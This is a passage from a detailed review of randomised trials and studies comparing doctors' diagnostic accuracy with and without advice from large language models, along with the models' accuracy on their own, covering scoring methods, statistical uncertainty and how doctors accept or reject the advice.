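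| Findings that count against each diagnosis, up to 2 points each | 6 |
| Final diagnosis (2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or too general one) | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

*AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes the one case of the six that the researchers published. A 76-year-old man had severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walked. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his heart arteries with a balloon and gave him the blood thinner heparin for 48 hours. He felt feverish and tired, and tests showed new anaemia and a build-up of waste products that healthy kidneys remove. The correct diagnosis was cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off from an artery wall and block smaller vessels.

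A doctor might also list internal bleeding caused by the heparin. Back pain and anaemia would support it, while calf pain on walking would count against it, because a bleed does not explain that. Each of these entries earns points even though bleeding is the wrong answer.

The final diagnosis is worth only about a tenth of the 19-point score, while the evidence for and against each diagnosis is worth nearly two-thirds. Suppose a doctor recognises cholesterol embolism, names two other plausible diagnoses, and gives good supporting findings and next steps, but leaves the "against" column blank. That doctor would earn 13 points, or 68%. A doctor who wrongly settles on internal bleeding but fills in every other box correctly would earn at least 17 points, or 89%.

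### Scores with and without GPT-4

| | Doctors without GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 119 | 125 | 18 (three runs on six cases) |
| Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Range of the middle half of scores | 63% to 84% | 66% to 87% | 82% to 97% |
| Median time per case | 565 seconds | 519 seconds | not applicable |

The median scores of the two groups of doctors differed by half a point on a 19-point grid. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the researchers estimated the benefit of GPT-4 at 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The trial therefore did not show augmentation, but it did not rule it out either, since a gain of 5 percentage points, for example, would fit the data. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 8 percentage points, so it could easily miss a smaller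 one.

Doctors with GPT-4 also had higher odds of reaching a final diagnosis that was at least partly right (1.9 times as high), but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, which includes no difference.

The trial also did not establish that GPT-4 saved time. After adjustment, doctors using GPT-4 were 82 seconds faster per case, but the confidence interval ran from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower. *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, nevertheless presents the saving as a benefit and quotes Goh as saying that the time saved could alone justify using language models. The data are too uncertain to support that.

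### GPT-4 on its own

GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it (confidence interval 2 to 30). This differs from the 18-point gap between the medians because it is adjusted with the same statistical model as the other estimates. This comparison made the trial famous, but it is much weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups of doctors.

Random assignment makes the two groups of doctors alike except by chance, so a difference between their scores can be attributed to GPT-4. GPT-4 alone was not one of the randomly assigned groups. The researchers refined a prompt over several rounds and gave it to GPT-4 with the full text of each case and the questions. They ran each case three times and left the replies unedited. Graders marked these 18 answers along with the doctors' answers, without knowing which were which. The analysis of GPT-4 alone was secondary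 and exploratory. It treated GPT-4 as a single participant who attempted each case three times, which partly explains the wide interval.

The paper concludes that GPT-4 alone did significantly better than both groups of doctors, but it gives a confidence interval only for the lead over doctors without GPT-4. The lead over doctors with GPT-4 would be about 14 points. If that estimate is equally uncertain, its interval would run from roughly 0 to 28 points.

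Still, the high score was probably not a fluke of one prompt. Everett and colleagues later graded 30 answers that a customised version of GPT-4 gave to the same six cases. They reported an average score of 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results section.

The 92% measures what GPT-4 could do with these cases when experts in prompting asked it the full question, not the quality of the help the doctors received. GPT-4 answered only when a doctor asked, and its answer depended on what the doctor typed. The break-even rule for a human reviewer assumes that the person has seen the AI's answer, but in this trial a doctor could lose the benefit of a correct answer by never asking for it.

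### Why access to GPT-4 helped so little

Goh and colleagues suggest poor prompting as the main explanation for why the doctors gained so little, though they did not design the trial to find the cause. A language model's replies can change a great deal with the wording of a request, and the doctors had no training in writing prompts. They propose teaching doctors to prompt or building ready-made prompts into hospital software.

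Jonathan Chen, the paper's senior author, read the saved conversations and told the New York Times that many doctors had treated GPT-4 as a search engine, asking short questions such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction realised that they could paste in the whole case and ask for a complete answer.

Doctors who pasted the whole case into GPT-4 did not score higher than those who used other approaches, which suggests that incomplete input was not the main problem. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) examined usable conversations from 22 of the 25 doctors, covering 95 cases. It sorted each case by how much of the text the doctor had entered: all of it, selected parts, the doctor's own summary, or only brief questions. Pasting everything and asking brief questions were the most common approaches.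 No approach was associated with higher scores, either in these cases or in 158 from a companion trial on treatment decisions.

This weakens the search-engine explanation but does not refute it. The doctors chose their own approach, and if they pasted in the cases they found hardest, that would hide a real benefit from pasting. Siden and colleagues also did not check what GPT-4 replied, so nobody knows whether doctors who pasted in a case got answers as good as the researchers got. Everett and colleagues showed doctors how to paste in the whole case, and those doctors scored 82% to 85%, against 75% without AI. But they also used a chatbot customised for the task, so the gain cannot be credited to pasting alone.

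Siden and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors who had each tried three cases with GPT-4. The interviews suggest why some did not give it the whole case. Some worried that too much text would overwhelm the chatbot. One felt that pasting in the case meant handing over the thinking. Others already had an answer in mind and wanted only a missing fact, so their short questions would reflect a settled diagnosis rather than a failure to understand the tool.

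If doctors who saw a full answer did no better than doctors who didn't, part of the loss probably arose after the answer arrived. Adam Rodman, also an author of the trial, read the conversations and told the New York Times that doctors tended to keep their own diagnosis when GPT-4 contradicted it. Where GPT-4 was right, these would be wrongful overrides, in the terms used for decision tasks. Rodman's evidence is first-hand, but no published count shows how often this happened or how often the doctor was right to resist. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error and took no part in the trial, attributed it to people's general overconfidence when they think they are right. The trial did not measure confidence, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, points out that it did not identify overconfidence as the cause. Stanford HAI's article also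 states that many doctors disagreed with GPT-4's diagnosis or disregarded it, but it infers this from the gap in scores, which is what needs explaining.

Chen has also suggested that the doctors knew more than they wrote down. People who feel sure of a diagnosis may see no point in writing out their reasoning, and experts often cannot explain how they reached a correct answer. The grid makes this plausible, because the median answer without GPT-4 lost 5 of the 19 points, and the final diagnosis can account for at most 2 of those 5. A language model easily fills in every box, while a doctor with about nine minutes per case may not bother to write why an unlikely disease is unlikely. But nobody has tested how much of the gap this explains. Even if it explains most of it, the scoring would not be entirely unfair to the doctors, since the instructions asked for the evidence on both sides.

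The transcripts partly support two of the explanations, that many doctors asked GPT-4 only narrow questions and that some dismissed answers that contradicted them. The effect of either on the scores has not been measured. The explanations that doctors were overconfident and that the scoring grid favours thorough writers remain conjecture.

### Limits of the trial

Each case was a finished summary. Someone had already asked the 76-year-old about his recent heart procedure, examined him, ordered the right blood tests and left out what did not matter. That is a large part of a doctor's work, and the trial did not test how well the doctors or GPT-4 do it. Lee Schwamm, a Yale neurologist interviewed in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026), gives the example of a patient who reports waking up dizzy with a "dead" arm. "Dizzy" may mean faint or that the room is spinning, and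 a "dead" arm may be numb or weak. These distinctions help to decide whether this is a stroke, and a chatbot that receives only a written record cannot examine the patient to make them.

The finished summaries also gave the doctors and GPT-4 the same facts, so the doctors had no contextual information to add, which made synergy harder to achieve. Goh and colleagues warn against taking the result as a reason to let language models diagnose without a doctor.

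Of the 25 doctors given GPT-4, 16 had used it less than once a month, including five who had never used it. Doctors who used it more often gained an estimated 5 points with it and the others lost half a point, but the intervals (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) are far too wide to show that practice matters. The researchers deliberately gave the doctors no training, because hospitals were giving staff chatbots with little or none.

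The sample was also small and narrow. Half of the doctors had been in practice for three years or less, nearly all were internists, and they were recruited through three academic medical centres. Six cases cannot represent medicine as a whole, and GPT-4 might have done better or worse on a different six.

### Later models without a doctor

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4. The broadest test of a successor on diagnosis is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which was led from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess and shares several authors with the trial. It mostly tested o1-preview, a September 2024 model that reasons at length before answering.

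On the same six cases, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, or 18.5 of 19 points, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress on this grid. Its estimated lead was 4 percentage points over GPT-4 alone, 19 over the doctors who had used GPT-4 and 20 over the doctors without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers graded only one o1-preview answer per case, six in total, and the interval for the lead over the doctors without GPT-4 ran from −0.4 to 41 percentage points.

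Larger tests show a clearer difference between the models. The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult cases for experts to solve, and researchers have used them to test diagnostic programs since the 1950s. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 of them. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. On 70 cases that an earlier study had given to GPT-4, o1-preview named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 89%, compared with 73% for GPT-4. Some of the 143 cases may have been in o1-preview's training data, but it did not do significantly worse on those published after its training ended (74%) than on earlier ones (80%).

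In another experiment relevant to Chen's suggestion about the grid, graders marked written reasoning about 20 teaching cases on a ten-point scale. o1-preview got a perfect mark on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. The researchers also counted how many of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in each list, which matters most for patient safety. On this measure, o1-preview did not do significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents, but with 18 or fewer answers per group, the test could have missed a real difference.

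The accuracy of o1-preview's probability estimates also varied. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of this study, compares them with ranges from the medical literature. In a case about possible heart disease, the chance of disease after a positive test should be 2% to 11%. o1-preview's median estimate was 11%, while GPT-4's was 69% and the 553 clinicians' was 70%. In a case about urinary infection, the chance after a positive test should be at most 8%, but o1-preview put it at 90% and the clinicians at 80%. A doctor who relied on o1-preview's estimate in the second case would be badly misled, even more than by a typical colleague's.

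The most realistic experiment used the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Two attending internists and the full version of o1 each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists, which a program had put into a common format to hide their source. For most lists, both graders said they could not tell whether the author was a person or an AI. The table shows how often the lists from each internist and from o1 contained the right diagnosis or a very close one.

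| Point in care | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

These lists contained no written reasoning, so o1 could not have gained its lead by filling in more boxes. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, o1 was right about 9 more of the 76 patients than one doctor and 13 more than the other. After the emergency doctor's examination, it led by 8 and 15 patients. At admission the differences were not significant. Rodman told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department.

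The records were messy, but nurses and doctors had already gathered the information in them. According to the preprint, the records included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis at the first assessment and, later, the emergency doctor's own reasoning about the patient. The two comparison doctors read the same records without meeting the patients, so the experiment compares second opinions based on paperwork. No doctors worked with o1, so the experiment cannot show augmentation or synergy. In a press release quoted by TechTarget, Brodeur said that a model may name the right diagnosis and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

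In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues claimed that o1-preview showed superhuman performance in every experiment. In the *Science* version, they dropped the word "superhuman" and acknowledged that the model did not clearly improve on earlier models at naming the dangerous diagnoses or on the trial's six cases.

By late 2026, o1-preview was two years old. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a newer system in which a coordinating program simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step. The system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Such cases would often go to a specialist, so the comparison is less informative about the ordinary patients generalists mostly see.

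*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* summarises a test of 21 recent models, several of them built for extended reasoning. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis from a complete case, but weaker at listing alternative diagnoses and handling uncertainty. Doctors need those two skills early, before the test results are in.

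## Other trials of doctors with AI advice

Besides the 2024 diagnosis trial, researchers have run many other trials of doctors working with a language model. Several scored doctors without AI, doctors with AI, and the AI alone. In these trials, doctors usually did better with advice than without it, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone. The gain from advice ranged from nothing to about 27 percentage points, and some of that variation probably comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

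### Treatment decisions with GPT-4

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) is a companion to the diagnosis trial. It concerns what to do for a patient, which often has no single right answer. The researchers give the example of a 2-centimetre nodule found by chance in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. Such a nodule has a high chance of being cancer. An immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to return, while repeated scans may be better for someone with a short life expectancy.

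The researchers randomly assigned 92 doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual references. Each doctor had an hour for five cases based on real patients, in which new information appeared in stages. Graders followed scoring rules that experts had agreed on for each case, giving points for appropriate answers but not deducting any for wrong ones.

Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and doctors without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment the gain was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), so the trial showed augmentation. The researchers also prompted GPT-4 alone five times on each case, and it scored 43.7%. Doctors with GPT-4 did roughly as well as GPT-4 alone, though the confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 points below GPT-4 alone to 7 points above.

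The treatment trial's positive result is compatible with the diagnosis trial's near-zero result, because a true gain of about 5 points would fit both. The treatment trial had nearly twice as many doctors, so it could detect a smaller effect.

The gain is harder to interpret because wrong answers lost no points, so a doctor could score by repeating GPT-4's suggestions without judging them. Longer answers scored higher, and adjusting for length cut the gain from 6.5 to 3.7 points. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case, but the gain was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time. The researchers rated the possible harm of the answers separately and found little difference. About 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 could have caused severe harm, compared with 7.5% without it.

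The same scoring should have made it easy to beat GPT-4, because a doctor who kept all of its good points and added a few more would have scored higher, up to the limit on each question. On average the doctors did not score higher, so they probably left out some of GPT-4's good points or had little to add.

### Answering first, then seeing the AI's answer

In both of these trials, doctors had to question GPT-4 themselves and might never have obtained its full answer. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) removed that step in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Their 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, completed 556 evaluations of ten complex cases. The 53 participants randomly assigned to the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise.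 An answer counted as right if the correct disease was among the doctor's top three diagnoses.

Doctors were right 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. The advice closed about half the gap between unaided doctors and GPT-5. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that the group without AI had no other reference sources, which may have made the advice look more useful than it would be in a hospital.

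Before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the doctors without AI. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so the difference may be due to chance, or doctors may put less effort into an answer they know they can revise. The doctors in the AI group improved by 32 percentage points on their own first answers but finished only 20 points ahead of the unaided group. A study that only compares the same doctors before and after advice could therefore exaggerate the benefit.

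In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of 40 rare diseases that affect bones, joints or muscles. Forty-two orthopaedic doctors in China diagnosed all 40 cases without access to references. Later the same day they diagnosed them again, this time with a main diagnosis and five alternatives from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the 27 mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among the 15 senior ones. Claude alone diagnosed 36 of the 40 cases correctly (90%).

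All 42 doctors improved, by between 17.5 and 35 points. But no group saw the cases twice without advice, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the advice and how much from a second look. Li and colleagues call their results exploratory for this reason. They also note that the text-only cases may have favoured the language model, since orthopaedic doctors normally rely on scans and physical examination.

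### Ways of presenting the advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of the advice matters. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to diagnose each one in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind one diagnosis.

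Only the step-by-step format produced a significant gain, 12.2 percentage points over radiologists without AI (5.3 to 19.2). The gain was 5.0 points with the single-diagnosis format (−1.8 to 11.8) and 2.5 points with the list format (−4.0 to 9.0). GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise when the model is wrong. Their data show this benefit in comparison with the list, but not with a diagnosis alone. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted it 30% of the time. Those who saw only a diagnosis adopted it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. Those with the list adopted its wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

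Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when prompted to reason step by step and on 75% when not. For the list, its first suggestion was right on 65%. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. When they compared only cases where the advice was equally good or bad in all three formats, the advantage disappeared. That comparison left out the cases in which the formats differed most, so it may have missed a real effect.

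Everett and colleagues, whose customised version of GPT-4 raised doctors' scores, also compared seeing the AI's analysis before answering with seeing it afterwards. They randomly assigned sessions to one order or the other. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before they gave their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, pasted their answers into the chatbot with the case, and then revised. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher overall, a difference that could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). They scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect patients most directly.

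Having doctors answer first is meant to keep their judgement independent of the AI, but in this trial their answers seem to have influenced the AI's analysis, which would make it less likely to correct their mistakes. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see how often the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first and in 3% when the AI did, although the researchers had instructed the model to disregard the doctor's answer.

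### Faster but no more accurate

In the ALLIANCE trial, an AI tool saved time without improving accuracy. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues released the results as a preprint in August 2026, and MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports them. The tool, Prof. Valmed, is a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. The registry entry, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes it as retrieval-augmented, meaning it looks up documents before it answers.

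The trial randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with the AI tool Prof. Valmed or in their usual way. About a quarter were rheumatologists. The doctors' most likely diagnosis was correct 33.3% of the time with the tool and 35.0% without it. Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%. Doctors with the tool took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

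Doctors using Prof. Valmed included the correct disease among their three suggestions more often (49.2% against 39.2%), but the difference was not significant. The tool alone included it 47.6% of the time. On both measures, the doctors with the tool scored almost the same as the tool alone, which would be expected if most of them adopted its answers. With only three cases, though, the scores depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose.

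In the group with the tool, accuracy rose from 22% before the advice to 33% after it. Doctors working in their usual way did just as well without the tool, so the gain may be no more than a doctor would get from looking things up. In the tool group, doctors' average rating of their own confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 39% to 57%, which widened the gap between the two from 17 points to 24.

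Advice does not always save time. It made no significant difference to how long doctors took in the nephrology trial, and doctors in the treatment trial took longer with GPT-4.

### The three scores compared

The table gives the results of trials that also tested the AI alone. Its last column shows how far the advice moved doctors from their unaided score towards the AI's score, as a percentage of the gap between the two. A figure of 100% means the team matched the AI, and a higher figure means the team did better than the AI.

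| Trial and AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment trial, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
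| Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mid-level doctors | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% | 56% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, senior doctors | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% | 79% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4, single diagnosis | baseline | baseline + 5.0 points | 75% | not calculated |
| Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4, ranked list | baseline | baseline + 2.5 points | 65% (first item), 80% (any of five) | not calculated |
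| Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | baseline | baseline + 12.2 points | 80% | not calculated |
| ALLIANCE, Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | no gap to close |

The percentages in the last column are rough because each depends on three uncertain scores. By the same calculation, GPT-4 closed only about a tenth of the gap in the 2024 diagnosis trial. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the score without AI comes from the first answers of the doctors who answered before the AI. In Li and colleagues' study, it is the participating doctors' own score from earlier that day.

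In one rheumatology trial, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), medical students with a language model did outperform the model alone. They also diagnosed more accurately than students with conventional resources, but took much longer, 505 seconds per case against 287. Knitza worked on this trial too. The doctors in ALLIANCE, which was in the same specialty, only matched a language model. The cases and participants differed, so the two trials do not show that students use AI better than doctors do.

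Tretow and colleagues pooled 42 studies of diagnosis, with 101 effect sizes, in a preprint summarised in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). Doctors with a language model were more accurate than doctors without one, with a Hedges' g of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). At that effect size, a typical doctor with a model would outscore about 59% of doctors without one. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025), pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors and found a similar effect of 0.20.

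The g of 0.22 measures augmentation, not synergy, and is less than half of the 0.53 that the 2026 meta-analysis found for generative AI across all kinds of tasks. The benefit varied with the specialty and the model, and most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. The AI may perform better on written cases than in practice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found that models outperformed people less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

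### Wrong advice planted on purpose

In all of these trials the AI made its own mistakes. Researchers can also plant errors to control exactly when the advice is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) did this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 223 people who said they were doctors, recruited through an online survey platform. Participants treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. A label, supposedly from an AI, marked 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

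The labels did not predict which patients would benefit from the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. As a result, in a group of 30 patients, about ten more went untreated than if participants had ignored the label, and about five more failed to recover.

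Participants then rated how well the drug worked from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups of patients was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. On average, participants rated it 69.5 for the patients marked as highly sensitive, which was too high, and 51 for the others, which was about right.

In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants still gave it to 78% of the patients falsely marked as highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effect at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

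The participants had enough information to discover both mistakes, but acting on the label made it look true. In the first experiment, the average participant treated about 27 of the 30 patients marked as highly sensitive and saw about 19 of the 30 recover. They treated about 17 of the other patients and saw about 14 in that group recover. Someone who counted recoveries would conclude that the label was roughly right. To discover that it was wrong, they had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients, which were the same in both groups.

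This is strong evidence that a confident label can bias doctors' judgement when they have no other information, but weaker evidence about hospitals. The participants knew nothing about the disease, the drug or the patients beyond the label, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible in that position. The experiments also had no group without labels and no group that received labels from a person. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public followed false labels in the same way, although the labels were not presented as coming from an AI. Doctors might therefore trust any official-looking classification as much as one from an AI.

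The participants' opinions of AI in general and of this AI made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug. Asking doctors whether they trust an AI may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will follow its mistakes.

An experiment that gives doctors only wrong AI advice can measure how often they follow it, but not how often they reject right advice, so it cannot show whether they would be better off trusting a real system more or less.

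### Missed errors and wrongful overrides

Some of the other trials give information on both wrongful overrides and missed errors. In the nephrology trial, doctors in the AI group were wrong at first in 178 cases where GPT-5's suggestion was right. They corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. Wrongful overrides thus reduced accuracy far more than missed errors did. However, one in 69 understates how easily a wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor, because the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor and could not have misled them.

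The rare-disease study shows the same pattern. Of 1,680 answers, 435 went from wrong to right after the advice, none went from right to wrong, and 437 stayed wrong. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong on four of the 40 cases. With 42 answers per case, those four account for at most 168 of the 437. So at least 269 times, a doctor saw the correct diagnosis at the top of the list and still gave a wrong one.

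No answer went from right to wrong, but that doesn't prove these doctors could resist bad advice. Most doctors in both groups had already missed the four cases that Claude got wrong, so few had a right answer to change. In one of the four, a rare disorder of chest development, the correct disease was among Claude's five alternatives. Most of the senior doctors got that case right on their second attempt despite Claude's wrong answer, but its list of alternatives may have made that possible.

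Among the radiologists, the balance between rejecting right advice and following wrong advice depended on the format of the advice. Spitzer and colleagues report how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right and when it was wrong. Combining these rates with the shares of right and wrong advice gives the approximate number of wrong answers from each error. The ranges reflect whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was also correct.

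| Format of the advice | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrongful overrides per 100 cases | Missed errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 10% to 19% | 25% to 31% | 7 to 14 | 6 to 8 |
| Ranked list of five | 12% to 25% | 63% to 80% | 8 to 16 | 22 to 28 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6% to 9% | 30% | 5 to 7 | 6 |

With the list, missed errors clearly did more harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop searching for other options because the five listed look like a complete set. With step-by-step reasoning, the two kinds of mistake were about equally common.

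These figures also show why rejecting bad advice is often not enough. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. If they had replaced every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the correct one, the group would have scored about 87%, above GPT-4's 80%. The group actually scored less than 80%, so at most about half of those rejections led to the correct diagnosis. A radiologist may see that a suggestion doesn't fit the scan without knowing the correct diagnosis.

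In ALLIANCE, Knitza and colleagues reported the opposite of the nephrology trial's result. Doctors often relied on the tool too much and seldom too little. The accuracy of the advice helps explain the difference. GPT-5, used in the nephrology trial, was right about three times in four, so doctors had many more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. Prof. Valmed, used in ALLIANCE, was right one time in three, so doctors had more chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The ALLIANCE doctors had also been right only 22% of the time before the advice, so accepting the tool's mistakes often meant replacing one wrong diagnosis with another.

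Even when AI advice helps on average, it leads some doctors to do worse. Everett and colleagues scored doctors' final diagnosis and next steps out of 4 points, before and after the doctors saw the AI's opinion. Scores rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. Everett and colleagues did not measure whether any of the changes that lost points would have harmed a patient.

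### Features that go with gains

The largest gains, of 20 points or more, came from the two studies in which the unaided doctors could not look anything up. In trials where the unaided doctors had their usual references, the gain was 2 points in the 2024 diagnosis trial, 6.5 in the treatment trial, 7 to 10 in Everett and colleagues' trial and none in ALLIANCE. The trials also differed in other ways, including the AI and the difficulty of the cases. But doctors have references at work, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to what an AI would add there.

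Doctors also gained more where they were further behind the AI, as the 2024 meta-analysis found for people in general. The gap was 31 to 48 points in the nephrology and rare-disease studies, 8 points in the treatment trial and nonexistent in ALLIANCE. Within a single study, being weaker at the start mattered much less. Mid-level orthopaedic doctors gained 27 points and senior ones 25, and the mid-level doctors' starting accuracy was almost unrelated to their improvement. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference between kidney specialists and other doctors, or between experienced and inexperienced ones, though their trial was too small to rule one out. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI mainly reduced the number of very low scores. Advice may therefore help doctors most on the cases they individually find hard, whatever their seniority.

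There is less evidence on how to present the AI's advice. Giving doctors the AI's full answer removes the risk that they never ask for it, and the studies that did this mostly found larger gains than the 2024 diagnosis trial. But doctors in the treatment trial improved with an ordinary chatbot, for which they had to write their own questions. A ranked list seems to be the worst format when its first item is often wrong. It is less certain whether showing step-by-step reasoning works better than giving only a diagnosis, because the diagnoses that came with reasoning were also more accurate.

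Training may also matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors took a course on using AI before the test. They scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% for doctors without one. This result doesn't separate the effect of the course from that of the model.

Little evidence suggests that doctors are more accurate when they must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. The doctors in the nephrology and rare-disease studies answered first and almost never gave up a right answer, but they also ignored a large share of the AI's correct suggestions. Neither study had a group that saw the advice from the start, so neither shows whether answering first caused this. The only trial here that randomly assigned the order, Everett and colleagues', found that answering first had no benefit overall and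 was a disadvantage on the final diagnosis and next steps. Spitzer and colleagues cite an older experiment with similar results, in which general practitioners used a different kind of decision aid. Its suggestions improved accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

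## Radiologists given AI probabilities for chest X-rays

In most of the trials above, a language model gave its diagnosis in words. Many AI tools for medical images instead give a probability for each disease, and the radiologist then forms their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this kind of advice on 227 professional radiologists. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet on average they did no better with it than without it.

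These results come from the version dated August 12, 2026, which supersedes the working paper of the same title by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023). Early accounts relied on the first version. In a tweet quoted by Discoveries in Health Policy (2023), Ethan Mollick wrote that the AI beat two-thirds of the radiologists and that they ignored its advice when it conflicted with their views. In the 2026 version, the AI beat 78% of the radiologists, and they did respond to it.

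### What the radiologists saw

The researchers recruited most of the radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. About 14% of the radiologists were based in the United States, and about 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. The radiologists read old X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford University's healthcare system, so their answers did not affect anyone's care.

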